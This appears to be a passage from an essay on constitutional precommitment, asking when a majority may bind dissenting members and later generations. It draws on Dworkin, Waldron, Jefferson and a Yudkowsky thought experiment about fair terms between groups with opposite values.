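When trustees enforce Mara's contract against her, they can say that she asked them to and that the contract expresses values she still holds. Neither justification works when they enforce a group's contract against a member who voted no or someone born later, because that person never gave permission and may never have held the contract's values.

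The exit rule also changes when a majority binds a whole group. Flora bears much of the harm herself if the diet she commits to turns out badly. But if 600 members bind all 1,000, the group's expected gain may exceed its expected loss even though the other 400 bear most of the risk. That net gain isn't enough to justify requiring those 400 to take a risk that others chose.

Some writers try to recast binding others as self-binding. Ronald Dworkin argued that a political community's act is in some sense the act of each member, including those who voted against it, much as a team's defeat is the defeat of every player. On this view, a nation that lasts for centuries can bind itself. Waldron thinks this stretches the idea of a self too far. A player may share in her team's defeat, but that doesn't give the captain authority over her personal finances.

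Support from a large majority doesn't make a precommitment democratic either, since people could vote to abolish voting. *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights* (González-Ricoy, 2013) defends precommitment against this objection from Waldron by setting out preliminary conditions that constitutional rights must meet to count as democratic.

Rothwell argues instead that people can have commitments they never chose, and that constitutions therefore commit later generations. Rothwell accepts that this is undemocratic and thinks it is meant to be. People do seem to inherit some obligations, but this shows only that unchosen commitments are possible. Each one still needs a reason that could be given to the people it binds.

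Preventing serious harm could justify binding later people. A country might entrench a ban on torturing conscious software because the software would have a claim not to be tortured, whether or not later citizens had consented to the ban. The need for a shared procedure could also justify binding them, provided the procedure gives everyone an equal part. Neither reason would normally justify making later people obey a moral conclusion that nobody yet knows.

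A thought experiment from Yudkowsky offers a useful test of the terms. He asks what advice he would give terrorists who are building a powerful AI and sincerely want to avoid a terrible mistake. Telling them to adopt his values would be pointless, so he looks for advice that people with opposite values could follow, and then tries to follow it himself. Members who want to help fish could apply this test by asking what rules they would want the hospitals' supporters to follow if the hospitals had the majority. They would probably want an honest record, a chance to argue back and no large, irreversible payments.

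Passing this test wouldn't mean the minority had consented, so the association could also let opponents leave with their share. If the 400 took 40 million dollars, the others could bind only themselves and the remaining 60 million. People born later can't leave before the decision. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should therefore expire with the generation that made it. An expiry date wouldn't help them if the earlier generation had already spent the money, so the association would have to leave some for them to decide how to use.
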